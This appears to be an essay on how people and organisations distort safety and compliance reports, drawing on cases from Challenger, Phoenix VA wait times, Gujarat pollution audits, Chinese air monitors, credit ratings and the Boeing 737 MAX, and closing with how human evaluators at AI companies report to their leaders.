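Charles O'Reilly and Karlene Roberts (1974) ran three experiments in which they controlled the information available to subjects. The subjects played roles in an organisation and chose which items to pass to a superior, a colleague or a subordinate. They sent favourable items upward more readily than unfavourable ones, and held back more when they had reason to distrust the recipient. The effect of trust supports Adams and Ferreira's model, in which a chief executive stops talking to his board once he expects it to use what he says against him. But the subjects had no real careers to protect,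 so the experiments show only the direction of the effect, not its size.

For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed 40 full-time employees who were also studying part-time for business degrees. Of these, 34 (85%) recalled at least one important concern that they had felt unable to mention, and only around half were usually at ease about voicing concerns. They most often kept quiet about the competence or performance of a colleague or supervisor.

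The 85% sounds alarming, but it doesn't measure how often people stay silent. Suppose an employee meets 20 important issues over several years and withholds each with a probability of 9%. The chance that she withholds at least one is

1 − 0.91²⁰ ≈ 0.85.

So the finding is compatible with both a workforce that reports more than nine issues in ten and one that reports hardly any.

The interviews are more useful on motives. According to Milliken and colleagues, employees most often feared that others would think badly of them and that this would damage relationships they valued. In the principal-agent models, an employee who gives a warning usually risks losing pay or a job. A company that protects both may still hear few warnings if employees expect their colleagues to see them as troublemakers.

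Employees also stay silent when they think speaking up is pointless. NYU Stern's *Sounds of Silence* describes this belief alongside the fear of repercussions, and cites a survey of 845 line managers in which only 29% of first-level supervisors thought their organisation encouraged people to express opinions openly. This closely resembles the case in cheap-talk models where the receiver ignores every message, so the sender has no reason to choose his words carefully. Later research summarised by NYU Stern, consisting of one experiment and two surveys, linked silence to feeling that one has little power at work. The link was much weaker among employees who regarded their supervisor as open to input. The surveys can't rule out that people who keep quiet for other reasons also describe their supervisors as closed.

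### Software projects that are always nearly finished

Software projects provide a better estimate of how often people distort formal reports, because project managers have to report progress regularly. Snow, Keil and Wallace (2007), in *The effects of optimistic and pessimistic biasing on software project status reporting*, surveyed project managers about how their reports differed from what they believed. *Positive Psychology in Information Technology Project Management* summarises the result as bias in more than 60% of reports. Snow and colleagues found that optimistic bias was over twice as common as pessimistic bias.

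As a rough illustration, out of 100 reports, 40 might be unbiased, 42 too optimistic and 18 too pessimistic. An executive who knows these proportions can correct her view of the whole portfolio by marking the average report down a little. She still can't tell which projects are in trouble, and if she marks every report down equally, her view of the 18 projects with pessimistic reports becomes less accurate. The bias therefore harms her mostly by depriving her of information about individual projects. An executive who takes the reports literally is also misled about the portfolio as a whole.

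The pessimistic reports don't fit a model in which every reporter wants to look good now. A manager may understate progress to get more time or staff, or to make the final result look impressive. In the conformity model, by contrast, managers would write pessimistic reports only if their boss was pessimistic.

The conditions for bias fit the models better. *Biased project status reports*, a survey of 91 professionals working on government systems, found that people were more likely to bias their reports on projects that were large, important and poorly controlled. Weak controls make lies less likely to be detected, and importance raises the reward for good news. *The Pitfalls of Project Status Reporting*, an article by Keil and colleagues in MIT Sloan Management Review, warns that putting a senior executive in charge of a project may increase misreporting, and that executives often ignore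 the bad news they receive. So giving a company's most dangerous project to its most powerful executive may reduce what the company learns about the project.

All these surveys depend on people admitting to bias and remembering it correctly. Some will conceal it, and others may remember their doubts as stronger than they were, especially if the project later failed. The managers also may not know the true state of their projects, so some of their honest reports will be wrong.

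### Inventing the numbers

Researchers can avoid relying on memory by observing the distortion as it happens. *Middle Managers and Corruptive Routine Translation* (den Nieuwenboer, da Cunha and Treviño, 2017) draws on 15 months of observation. According to Ethical Systems' *Middle Meddling*, one of the three researchers worked inside a telecommunications company with about 10,000 employees and observed its desk sales teams, which had targets for both sales and sales-related work.

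The teams couldn't meet the targets because they had too few customers, too little time and poor knowledge of the products. Treviño told Penn State that the middle managers understood this, but their bonuses depended on their teams' results and some feared for their jobs. The managers looked for weaknesses in how the company tracked performance, used them to make their staff appear successful, and got their staff to take part in the deception.

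Pay that depends on a report nobody checks gives people a reason to inflate it, so the principal-agent models explain the managers' motive well, but they explain the staff's behaviour less well. In Prendergast's model, a worker guesses what his boss wants to hear. Here the boss told workers what to record for someone further up, and the two levels that might have checked each other worked together. As a result, senior managers didn't learn that the teams were failing or that the targets were unrealistic. Because the researchers saw both the work and the figures, this is unusually direct evidence of inflated reports, though it comes from a single company and can't show how common the practice is.

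In another case, auditors measured the gap. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs hospitals for former soldiers, and in 2014 it aimed to see patients within 14 days. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Patient Wait Times, Scheduling Practices, and Alleged Patient Deaths* (2014) examined a sample of 226 first primary care appointments at the Phoenix hospital system.

| | Phoenix's figures | Auditors' figures |
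|---|---|---|
| Average wait | 24 days | 115 days |
| Share waiting more than 14 days | 43% | 84% |

The VA Office of Inspector General described how schedulers could produce such figures. A scheduler would find the next free appointment, offer it to the patient, and record its date as the one the patient had wanted, so the computer showed a wait of zero days. Waiting times counted in the hospital leaders' performance appraisals, which affected their awards and pay.

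Even the false figures showed Phoenix missing its target for 43% of these patients. If lying had no downside, the hospital could have reported that it saw everyone on time. The pattern looks more like Kartik's model, in which reporters exaggerate until a further lie would do them more harm than good. But some of the gap may come from staff who misunderstood the scheduling rules, and the falsification may have been partial because only some schedulers took part.

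Attentive readers in Washington had good reason to doubt the VA's reported waiting times. The veterans' group IAVA (2014) counted 18 reports by the Inspector General since 2005 on problems with VA scheduling. But readers who suspected that waits were longer than reported still couldn't tell which veterans were waiting. The interim audit found about 1,700 who were not on the official waiting list and so might never have received an appointment. The Washington Times (2014) reported that the final audit found more than 3,500 on unofficial lists. The auditors documented poor care but couldn't conclusively attribute any deaths to the delays.

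### The Challenger estimates

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its solid rocket boosters because the rubber O-rings that sealed it failed in the cold. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated, found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while NASA's management put it at 1 in 100,000.

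Feynman also asked about the main engines alone. *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, the appendix he wrote for the commission, gives four estimates for them.

| Who made the estimate | Chance of failure due to the engines |
|---|---|
| Independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer | 1 in 10,000 |
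| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |

Feynman (1987) later described how he collected some of these estimates. At Marshall, he asked three engineers and their manager to each write down an estimate of the risk. The engineers all wrote about 1 in 200 (Feynman's appendix gives 1 in 300). The manager wrote that he could not quantify it. When Feynman pressed him, he said he was 100% confident, then "minus epsilon", with epsilon equal to 1 in 100,000.

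The shuttle's first 24 flights, all completed safely, could hardly settle whether the risk of losing a shuttle was 1 in 100 per flight or 1 in 100,000, as management claimed. The chance of 24 safe flights was 0.99²⁴, or about 79%, at the higher risk and almost 100% at the lower one. Someone who initially thought the two figures equally likely should therefore have been only 56% confident in management's figure after those flights. The loss of the 25th flight should have cut that confidence to about 0.1%.

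The engineers were also too optimistic. NASA later re-estimated the early risks using 30 years of experience, and collectSPACE reports the results as 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16, including Challenger's last. On those figures, the shuttle had only about a 7% chance of surviving its first 24 flights. Poor communication between engineers and managers cannot explain why the engineers' own estimates were wrong by a factor of about ten. However, Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, warns that it is easy to point to risks that have become obvious after 30 years.

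#### Strategy, optimism or lost detail

Managers had a motive to exaggerate the shuttle's reliability. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* recounts that in the early 1970s the President, Congress and the budget office were all sceptical of the shuttle, so NASA had to show that the shuttle would be highly reliable to keep its funding. The estimates of engine risk are also consistent with bias from the estimators' interests. The independent adviser gave the highest estimate, and the manufacturer's engineers were far more confident than NASA's own.

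But managers also used their figure for decisions inside the programme. Feynman says that when a safety officer wanted to fit explosive charges so that ground control could destroy a shuttle falling towards a city, senior officials told the officer the shuttle was too safe to need them. If they had invented the figure only for Congress, we would expect them to have used a more realistic one for their own decisions.

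Feynman suggested that NASA's leaders had promised Congress too much and then preferred not to hear about the engineers' difficulties, because ignorance let them repeat the promises sincerely. He admitted that many people had told him this theory was wrong. The theory resembles Pei's model, in which a sender never acquires information that he would only have to hide. A NASA paper, *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*, supports it by reporting that the agency had earlier stopped estimating risk during the Apollo moon programme, because the estimates were disturbingly high and it wanted to avoid alarming the public.

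The sociologist Diane Vaughan gives sincere error a larger role. Her 1996 book, summarised in Psych Safety's *The Challenger Launch Decision*, rejects the common story that managers knowingly overrode the engineers to keep to the schedule. In her account, hot gas had damaged O-rings on earlier flights, but each fix seemed to work and the shuttle kept coming back. People gradually came to see the damage as normal, a process she called the *normalisation of deviance*.

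Feynman's appendix contains an example of such reasoning. On one flight, gas had eroded an O-ring to a third of the depth at which it failed in tests, and officials described this as a safety factor of three. The designers had intended no erosion, so any erosion meant that the joint was behaving in a way nobody fully understood. Models of strategic reporting do not account for this mistake, because the officials seem to have believed what they said.

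Reports also lost detail as they moved up the hierarchy. Four levels certified in turn that the shuttle was ready to fly: the contractor for each part, project managers at Marshall, the shuttle programme manager, and a senior official at headquarters. *The Contributing Cause of The Accident*, by the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, records that the booster project manager had imposed a formal restriction on launches because of the O-rings and waived it six times in a row. The top two levels did not know about the restriction or the waivers. The readiness papers for the flight were several inches thick but did not mention the O-rings.

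On the evening before the Challenger launch, engineers at Thiokol, which made the boosters, argued against launching in the cold. Thiokol's management backed them at first, then reversed its position. Stanley Reinartz, a manager at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, confirmed to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that he had decided not to take the matter to the next level. The commission thought it highly unlikely that the people at the top would have launched if they had known all the facts. *The Silent Safety Program*, a chapter of the commission's report, notes that nobody had invited a safety representative to the discussion, so NASA's safety staff could not have told them either.

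Of these events, Thiokol's reversal looks most like conformity. A vice-president who had opposed the launch changed his mind after someone told him to put on his "management hat" instead of his engineering one. Reinartz's silence is harder to classify. Managers at his level believed that the joints had ample margin, and if he considered the problem solved, he could have left it out of his report without meaning to hide anything.

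Lost detail therefore explains much of what the top officials didn't know about the O-rings, but not the engine estimates. The manager at Marshall was a trained engineer who worked alongside the people whose estimate was 500 times higher than his. He gave his answer after the accident, when an inflated claim was more likely to embarrass him than to help. His optimism seems to have been sincere, perhaps encouraged by years of defending the programme.

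Some information also went missing because workers had to report it in writing, a reason unrelated to incentives or optimism. Feynman found that the workers who assembled the shuttle had noticed many problems and thought of ways to fix them, but many of them weren't good at writing memos.

### What failures leave out

People study Challenger and Phoenix because something went wrong, so these cases are poor guides to how often organisations distort bad news or how much harm results. Suppose engineers object to 100 of 1,000 launches and managers overrule them every time. Two of those 100 launches end in disaster, and so does one of the other 900. Investigators who examine only the three disasters will find an overruled warning in two of them. They won't see the 98 launches that went ahead despite a warning and ended safely, so they can't tell whether ignoring a warning brings a 2% chance of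 disaster or a 50% one. Those 98 include both false alarms and real dangers that, by luck, caused no harm.

Investigators also search a failed organisation much harder than a successful one. Thousands of people worked on the shuttle, and a thorough search would probably have turned up worried memos about many parts that never failed. When managers listen and fix a problem, there is usually no disaster and so no public inquiry.

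Feynman saw part of this difficulty. The main engines had worked perfectly on Challenger's last flight, so he asked whether an investigation as detailed as the one into the boosters would find the same weaknesses in the engines, and it did. For example, US aviation regulators treat a cracked turbine blade as a failure, but NASA had come to count only a blade that broke completely, and no engine had yet failed by that definition.

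By contrast, NASA's engineers and managers communicated well about the shuttle's flight software, and they didn't relax their standards from one flight to the next. A separate group tested the programmers' work as a hostile customer would, and everyone took errors found at that stage very seriously. The software team worked for the same agency under the same pressure for funds, so neither the agency nor the pressure can be enough on its own to produce distorted reports. However, Feynman examined only a few systems, and software may be easier to test than a rocket engine. He also found that NASA had lower standards for the sensors that supplied the computers with data. It kept using an unreliable type of temperature sensor for 18 months, until two failed at once and it had to call off a launch.

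## Evidence on self-reports and paid auditors in regulated industries

Finding out how often people distort safety reports in general, not just before disasters, requires checking routine reports against new measurements. Economists did this for factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat, then changed the auditors' incentives to see whether the reports improved.

### Factories that hired their own auditors

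Plants in Gujarat that could pollute heavily must send the state regulator an audit every year. An auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the plant's smoke and waste water, and writes the report. Under the original system, which the state's High Court introduced in 1996, the plant chose and paid the auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) is a study, conducted with the regulator, of all 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to file these audits.

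Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, couldn't audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for an inaccurate report. Despite these seemingly strict rules, many auditors can't have taken all the readings they reported. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study.

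Near the end of the experiment, staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to a sample of plants under the original system and repeated the auditors' measurements. Duflo and colleagues call these visits *backchecks*. The table compares the two sets of readings for airborne particles.

| Particle reading | Auditors | Backchecks |
|---|---|---|
| Above the legal limit | 7% | 59% |
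| Between 75% and 100% of the limit | 73% | 19% |
| Below 75% of the limit | 20% | 22% |

Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell in a narrow band just under the limit, a pattern economists call *bunching*. The backchecks didn't show this pattern. They would have if plants had cleaned their smoke just enough to comply, or if officials had set the limit at a level that most plants already met. The auditors had evidently made up many of their readings, and probably chose numbers just under the limit because a very clean result might have looked suspicious.

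Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed that the plant complied. An auditor who never took a reading knew that he hadn't measured the pollution, even if he didn't know that the plant was over the limit. Some of the invented numbers were probably too high, because auditors found it cheaper to write down a routine pass than to document an unusually clean plant. A plant that had paid for good filters could therefore look the same in the audits as one that was breaking the law.

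These reports gave the regulator almost no information. Out of 100 plants, about 41 met the particle limit, but the auditors passed 93. Even if the auditors passed every plant that complied, a regulator who saw a pass could be only 44% sure (41/93) that the plant was within the limit, compared with 41% without any report.

The regulator doesn't seem to have been fooled. It considered the audits useless for enforcement and gave them little more than a formal review. The factories went to court to have the audits abolished, arguing that the regulator never followed up on them. The audits continued even though neither side believed in them. In the terms used for biased reports, the problem was a loss of information, and the regulator knew about it.

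### What happened when the plant no longer chose

Duflo and colleagues picked about half of the plants at random for a new system, which ran for two years. It changed four things:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and leave a small profit.
- College staff repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds but not which plants the staff would visit.
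- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The new system cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%, but didn't end them. Auditors still put 39% of particle readings in the band just under the limit, compared with 14% in the backchecks.

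The audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time were 18 percentage points less likely to report that a pollutant was within the limit when they worked under the new system. So the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. The result is also evidence against the idea that years of dependence on clients had left the auditors unable to judge fairly, since they could report more accurately as soon as it was in their financial interest.

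The accuracy bonus resembles the pay scheme that produces yes-men in Prendergast's model, because it rewards the auditor for agreeing with someone else's estimate. It works better here because the auditor reports before anyone does the backcheck, so his only good way to predict its result is to measure the plant properly.

Because an auditor visits many plants, a 20% chance of a backcheck at each one makes at least one check likely. If he invents readings at ten plants, and the checks are independent, he has only about an 11% chance of escaping them all (0.8¹⁰). Pollution also varies from week to week, so one mismatch proves little, but readings that are nearly always lower than the backchecks are harder to explain. This depends on having many similar cases, so backchecks would reveal much less of a pattern in the work of an evaluator who assesses two or three products a year.

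#### Why nobody knows which part worked

Every plant under the new system got the whole package, so the experiment can't show how much each part contributed. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test the parts one by one. They also expected some of them to fail alone:

- If a central fund pays but plants still choose their auditors, lenient auditors will get more work.
- If officials only add backchecks, auditors still gain from a reputation for leniency.
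- If officials assign auditors at random but let the price stay below the cost of the work, the auditors can't afford to take the readings.
- If auditors earn more and nobody checks them, they can simply keep the money.

The accuracy bonus began only in the second year, so there is some evidence of its effect. Reported pollution at plants under the new system had been falling, but it jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the bonus started and then began to fall again. The other plants showed no such jump. This suggests the bonus made auditors more honest, but Duflo and colleagues didn't randomise its timing, so something else that changed at the new year could have affected the treated plants.

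#### Cleaner plants, but only the dirtiest

Better reports also led the factories to pollute less. About six months after the last audit, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at plants under the old one. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few very high readings at plants under the old system account for part of the gap, which shrinks to 0.11 standard deviations when the most extreme 1% of readings are capped.

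The share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose. The dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions, probably because of how the regulator enforced the limit. When its inspectors found pollution less than 1.5 times the limit, it threatened to close the plant or cut off its electricity in under 10% of cases. Above ten times the limit, it did so in over 70%. A plant slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report, so it had little reason to clean up.

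Each year, under both systems, about three in ten plants filed no audit, although the law allowed the regulator to shut them down for it. Plants could claim, sometimes correctly, that the rule didn't apply to them. Duflo and colleagues found signs that under the old system especially dirty plants were among those that didn't file. Dye's model of disclosure predicts that reporters with bad news will stay silent when they can hide among those with a legitimate excuse.

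The experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the people rechecking the audits might eventually collude with the auditors. Gujarat still adopted the approach, and its revised audit scheme of January 2015 included random assignment, set fees and rechecks by academic auditors, according to 3ie, which funds evaluations of public programmes.

### Rewarding an auditor through another contract

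China tried part of the same remedy on a much larger scale. City leaders had been managing their own air monitoring stations while their superiors judged them partly on the readings. Officials had sprayed water near the sensors to lower the readings, and in one city they had stuffed cotton or gauze into the samplers. In 2016 the central government transferred the stations from the cities to six private firms. It chose the firms, assigned them to cities and covered their costs.

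Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026), in *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, found that the cities then began to give other work to the firms running their pollution monitoring stations. The chance that a city had awarded a contract to the firm running its own stations rose by 16.6 percentage points, from a base of 12.5%. The increase came from cities whose leaders were still young enough for promotion. After such a contract, the stations reported less pollution, but satellite measurements showed no change. Environmental officials also took less action against polluting firms near the stations.

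Fisman and colleagues estimate that in the cities that awarded such contracts, collusion undid between 65% and 130% of the improvement the reform would have brought. The estimate is rough, satellites measure air quality less precisely than ground stations, and the contracts were not randomly assigned. But it is hard to think of an innocent reason for reported pollution to fall after a city awards an unrelated contract while actual pollution stays the same.

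In Gujarat, the researchers stopped plants from choosing or paying their auditors, and the bonus and backchecks gave auditors something to lose by taking a bribe. China's reform cut only the direct payment, so the firms could still earn more by pleasing a city than by reporting accurate readings. Proposals to have outside firms audit AI developers would have the same problem if those firms could also sell the developers consulting or software.

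### False numbers and changed behaviour

A suspiciously good reading can come from a false report, from people changing what they do while someone is measuring, or from people arranging for nobody to measure when the reading would be bad. A backcheck by a second inspector catches an invented number, but it won't catch the other two problems if it happens at the same time as the original test.

#### Deaths that stop at the ceiling

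In 2004, China gave each province ceilings for several kinds of accidental death. Officials would find it harder to win promotion if their province exceeded a ceiling. *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government* (Fisman and Wang, 2017) found that the distribution of reported deaths changed sharply at the ceilings, which suggests manipulation.

Suppose a province has a ceiling of 100 deaths and averages 100 a year. If officials only count the deaths, totals of 100 and 101 are almost equally likely, at about 4% each. If many provinces were at or just under their ceilings and very few were just above, that would mean someone had intervened to keep totals from exceeding the ceiling.

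This evidence is weaker than the evidence from Gujarat because nobody recounted the deaths. Officials who saw the total approach the ceiling in December could have left deaths out, moved them to another category or delayed reporting them until January. They could also have closed a dangerous mine for the rest of the year, which would have saved lives. A jump at exactly the ceiling is hard to produce through safety work alone, since nobody controls accidents that precisely, but some of the effect could reflect a real drop in deaths.

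Fisman and Wang also found that accidental deaths fell more in provinces that gave safety incentives to municipal officials as well. The incentives may have worked better when they reached the people closest to the danger, or more officials may have had a reason to underreport deaths. We can't tell from the provinces' own reports which explanation matters more.

#### Cleaner air on the day of the test

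In the United States, many air monitors take a reading only one day in six, because daily monitoring costs about twice as much. The Environmental Protection Agency publishes the dates a year ahead. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used 13 years of satellite data to compare the air near these monitors on days when they were running and days when they were off.

Zou found that particle pollution near monitors that ran every sixth day was 1.6% lower on monitored days than on other days. The gap grew to more than 7% when a county's recent readings had come close to the legal limit, and nearly disappeared when its recent air quality had been good. Zou found no six-day pattern near monitors that ran every day, and the gap near a monitor that ran every sixth day went away once the monitor closed. The monitoring schedule probably caused the gap, since it is hard to think of anything else that would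 follow a six-day cycle.

Every reading in this case could be accurate, but a regulator who doesn't know about the gap would still be misled, because she would treat the monitored days as typical. If pollution is 100 on five unmonitored days and 98.4 on the monitored sixth day, the true average is 99.7, so the official reading is 1.3% too low. If pollution is 7% lower on the monitored day, the reading is 5.9% too low. The error is largest for the counties closest to breaking the law.

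Local governments seem to have played some part in this. Zou found that in 346 cities and metropolitan areas, public warnings asking people to pollute less, for example by driving less, were 10% more likely on days when the monitors were running. Counties with large gaps also tended to have industries that could cut production for a day, especially wood product manufacturers.

More inspectors would do little about this if they came on the same published dates. Unannounced dates or daily monitoring would help. Zou estimates that daily monitoring would cost about $20,000 more per site each year, based on 1993 government figures.

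#### Monitors that go quiet

*What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) examines whether local governments in the United States avoid bad air quality readings by stopping their monitors. These governments often run the monitors that show whether their own areas comply with air quality standards. They also forecast air quality and warn the public when they expect it to be poor. If monitors stopped only by chance, they would be no more likely to stop on days with warnings than on other days.

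Mu and colleagues tested more than 1,300 pollution monitors and found 14 metropolitan areas with clusters of monitors whose shutdowns followed a suspicious pattern. A single missing day proves nothing, since monitors need repairs and bad air might clog them. But if readings are missing on polluted days, a reader who sees only the recorded ones will tend to think the air is cleaner than it is, just as a doctor who reads only published drug trials will tend to think the drugs work better than they do. The local government's pollution warnings are useful because they show what it expected before it knew whether a reading would exist.

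### Raters and garages that need customers

When a company can switch auditors, its auditor has a reason to judge leniently, because a strict judgement may lose the customer. This is true even if the company never asks the auditor to lie.

Credit ratings are a well-known case. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled loans and other debts into securities called *collateralised debt obligations* (CDOs). They divided each CDO into slices that would take losses in a fixed order, and the safest slices received the top rating, AAA. Investors relied on the ratings because they found it hard to assess the debts themselves, but the issuer paid the rating agency.

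Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, examined 916 CDOs. A leading rating agency often allowed a larger AAA slice than its own main model implied. The adjustments were largest for the CDOs with the smallest model-implied AAA slices, and CDOs with larger adjustments later suffered worse downgrades. We would expect the adjustments to have made the ratings more accurate if the analysts had been adding knowledge that the model lacked.

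The agency also appears to have ignored useful signals from its own employees. One group gave CDOs their initial ratings, and another, whose work was less closely tied to winning business, monitored them afterwards. Griffin and Tang (2011), in *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?*, found that CDOs the first group had rated on more favourable assumptions were more likely to be downgraded later.

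The downgrades are the closest the ratings evidence comes to a backcheck, but they happened during an extraordinary crisis, and an analyst who sincerely believed that house prices would keep rising would also have been too generous. A comparison by Strobl and Xia, which Duflo and colleagues mention, deals better with this problem. It looked at companies rated both by an agency they paid and by one that investors paid. The gap between the two ratings was larger when the company-paid agency had more business at stake, and general optimism wouldn't produce that pattern.

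Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, found that AAA slices rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than slices rated by only one of them, even though investors paid more for slices with two AAA ratings. If agencies judge independently, a second rating should help catch unsafe slices. For example, an unsafe slice with a 20% chance of fooling any one agency would have only a 4% chance of fooling two.

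That counts against the simplest explanation, in which agencies rate honestly and issuers publish only the ratings they like. If that were the whole explanation, a slice rated favorably by both agencies should have been safer. Competing agencies may instead have relaxed their standards to keep up with each other. The theory of cheap talk already implied this risk, since two evaluators who both want approval can agree to give it.

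Competition has a similar effect on vehicle emissions tests. In New York State, private garages carry out these tests, and drivers can choose which garage to use. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests from more than 11,000 garages. Garages with more competitors nearby passed a higher share of vehicles, and they were more likely to lose a customer whose car they had failed.

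The state restricted what garages could charge, so they couldn't compete much on price, but they could compete by being lenient. Nobody retested the cars, so the leniency is inferred from pass rates. The result is still useful because every garage had the same legal limit and the same regulator, while how easily drivers could find another garage varied.

### What Boeing told the regulator

The manufacturer of a new aircraft knows far more about it than the regulator does. For the 737 MAX, the regulator also relied on Boeing's employees for much of the checking. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor reading.

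The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some of a manufacturer's engineers certify parts of an aircraft on its behalf. Boeing went on paying these people and managing their careers. The transportation committee of the House of Representatives, which published its findings in 2020, described an internal Boeing survey from 2016 in which 39% of them said they had felt undue pressure. Another 29% said that they worried about the consequences of reporting it. (The groups may overlap.)

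Boeing also stood to gain if the regulator did not require simulator training for the MAX. Airlines wanted pilots who already flew the older 737 to move to the MAX without this expensive training. The committee found that Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the regulator required it. The committee also found that in 2013 Boeing staff worried that presenting MCAS as a new function could lead to more certification work and training, and planned to describe it outside the company as an addition to an existing system.

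A group at the FAA decided how much training pilots needed. Boeing told this group that MCAS would operate only in an unusual high-speed manoeuvre, but later extended it to much lower speeds. In a 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots learned of the change in 2016 and deceived the group about it. The group removed MCAS from its report on the aircraft's training, and the pilots' manuals also omitted it.

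People still disagree about who deceived whom. Prosecutors charged one of the two, Boeing's chief technical pilot Mark Forkner, and a jury acquitted him in 2022. On learning of the change, he had written to his colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had withheld information from him and that he was a scapegoat. If he believed his original statement when he made it, it wasn't an inflated report, and the dispute is over what he understood later and whether he should have corrected the statement.

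The two accounts also differ on how far the misconduct spread. The agreement with the Justice Department said that it wasn't pervasive and that senior managers hadn't helped with it, while the House committee described a wider culture of concealment at Boeing. The agreement is good evidence of what Boeing was willing to admit, but weaker evidence of how far the misconduct spread, because both sides had reasons to reach a deal and a narrow account suited Boeing.

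The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that the FAA's flight test staff had known about the change. Key certification engineers and the people responsible for training said they had not. Boeing had not submitted certification documents describing the change, but some of the information still reached the FAA. It did not get to the people there who needed it, and better incentives at Boeing would not have fixed that failure.

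### Why pilots report their own mistakes

The same regulator receives a great deal of unwelcome news through the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others can report a mistake or a hazard to NASA, which can't punish pilots and removes names before passing anything on.

The FAA also generally won't fine a pilot or suspend his licence for unintentionally breaking a rule if he sent in a report within ten days. This protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations, and a pilot can't use it if the FAA has found him in violation within the previous five years. People have filed more than a million reports.

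In Levitt and Snyder's model, the principal has to pay the reporter for a warning because giving it loses him his bonus. Under the FAA's reporting program, a pilot who keeps quiet risks more than one who reports, because he has no protection if someone else notices his mistake. The FAA gives up some penalties and in return learns about errors it would probably never have discovered.

But the system can't show how common a hazard is, because people choose whether to report. A rule change or an article in a pilots' magazine can bring in more reports even when the danger hasn't changed. Nobody checks most reports against a recording of the flight. The number of reports is better evidence that people are willing to report than that their reports are complete or accurate.

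The system also works better for reporting individual mistakes than for exposing what a company keeps secret. After the first 737 MAX crash, a pilot used it to complain that the flight manual was badly inadequate and that pilots hadn't received enough information about the aircraft. But the pilot couldn't report how Boeing had designed the software. The engineers who could have reported this were protecting a product and their employer's contracts, and immunity from an FAA penalty would have been little use to them.

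### The conditions that make distortion worse

A sharp threshold gives people a strong reason to change a result by a small amount. Suppose a plant pays a fine of 100 if it exceeds a limit of 150, however slightly. Reporting 149 instead of 151 saves it 100. If it instead pays 1 for each unit over the limit, the same lie saves only 1. The studies show that distortion is concentrated around thresholds, in the auditors' readings in Gujarat, at the death ceilings and in American counties close to the air quality limit. They don't show that removing a threshold would make people honest. In Gujarat, the regulator's penalties became harsher as pollution rose, and the auditors still reported readings just under the limit.

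Distortion is also easier when the reader can't or doesn't measure the result herself. The Gujarat regulator could have sent its own staff to recheck audits but didn't do so routinely, and investors couldn't easily rebuild a rating agency's model. But even a perfectly accurate monitor gives an American regulator a flattering picture if everyone knows which day it will run.

The emissions tests provide the strongest evidence on checkers whom the reporter can replace, because competition among testers varied while the limit and the regulator stayed the same, although this wasn't a randomised experiment. The Gujarat experiment was randomised, but the researchers removed the plant's choice of auditor and added backchecks at the same time, so the result supports making both changes without showing how much either would achieve alone. The Chinese cities could influence firms that they had no power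 to dismiss, so a checker's independence depends on whether the reporter can reward it in any way.

All of this evidence comes from hazards that outsiders could eventually measure. Researchers could expose the auditors because a second person could measure the same chimney ten days later, and they could check whether monitored days were typical because a satellite measured pollution on the unmonitored days. When nobody can take a second measurement, the people reporting have more freedom to distort and researchers are less likely to find out, so a lack of documented cases is weak evidence that the reports are honest.

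## What AI developers tell their own leaders and boards

Researchers could measure how far Gujarat's auditors distorted their readings because other people measured the same chimneys. There is no comparable check on what evaluators at AI companies tell their superiors, so the evidence is more limited. It consists of company policies, one insider's detailed account, sworn testimony from a lawsuit, and a few decisions that became public.

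### Do the models' premises hold?

In the yes-man model, a worker's pay depends on his superior's opinion of his report. Evaluators at AI companies also work for people who judge them. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's safety policy, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that he expects leadership would be annoyed if staff missed one of the company's public safety goals, and that performance reviews would reflect it. This gives staff a reason to do the work, but also to say they have finished it and to propose goals they know they can meet.

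Staff at AI companies often own shares too, which creates a different bias. An evaluator with shares gains from findings that let a product launch, whatever his boss thinks. A commenter on Karnofsky's post was astonished that people could discuss the new policy at length without mentioning how rich Anthropic's leaders would become if the company went public.

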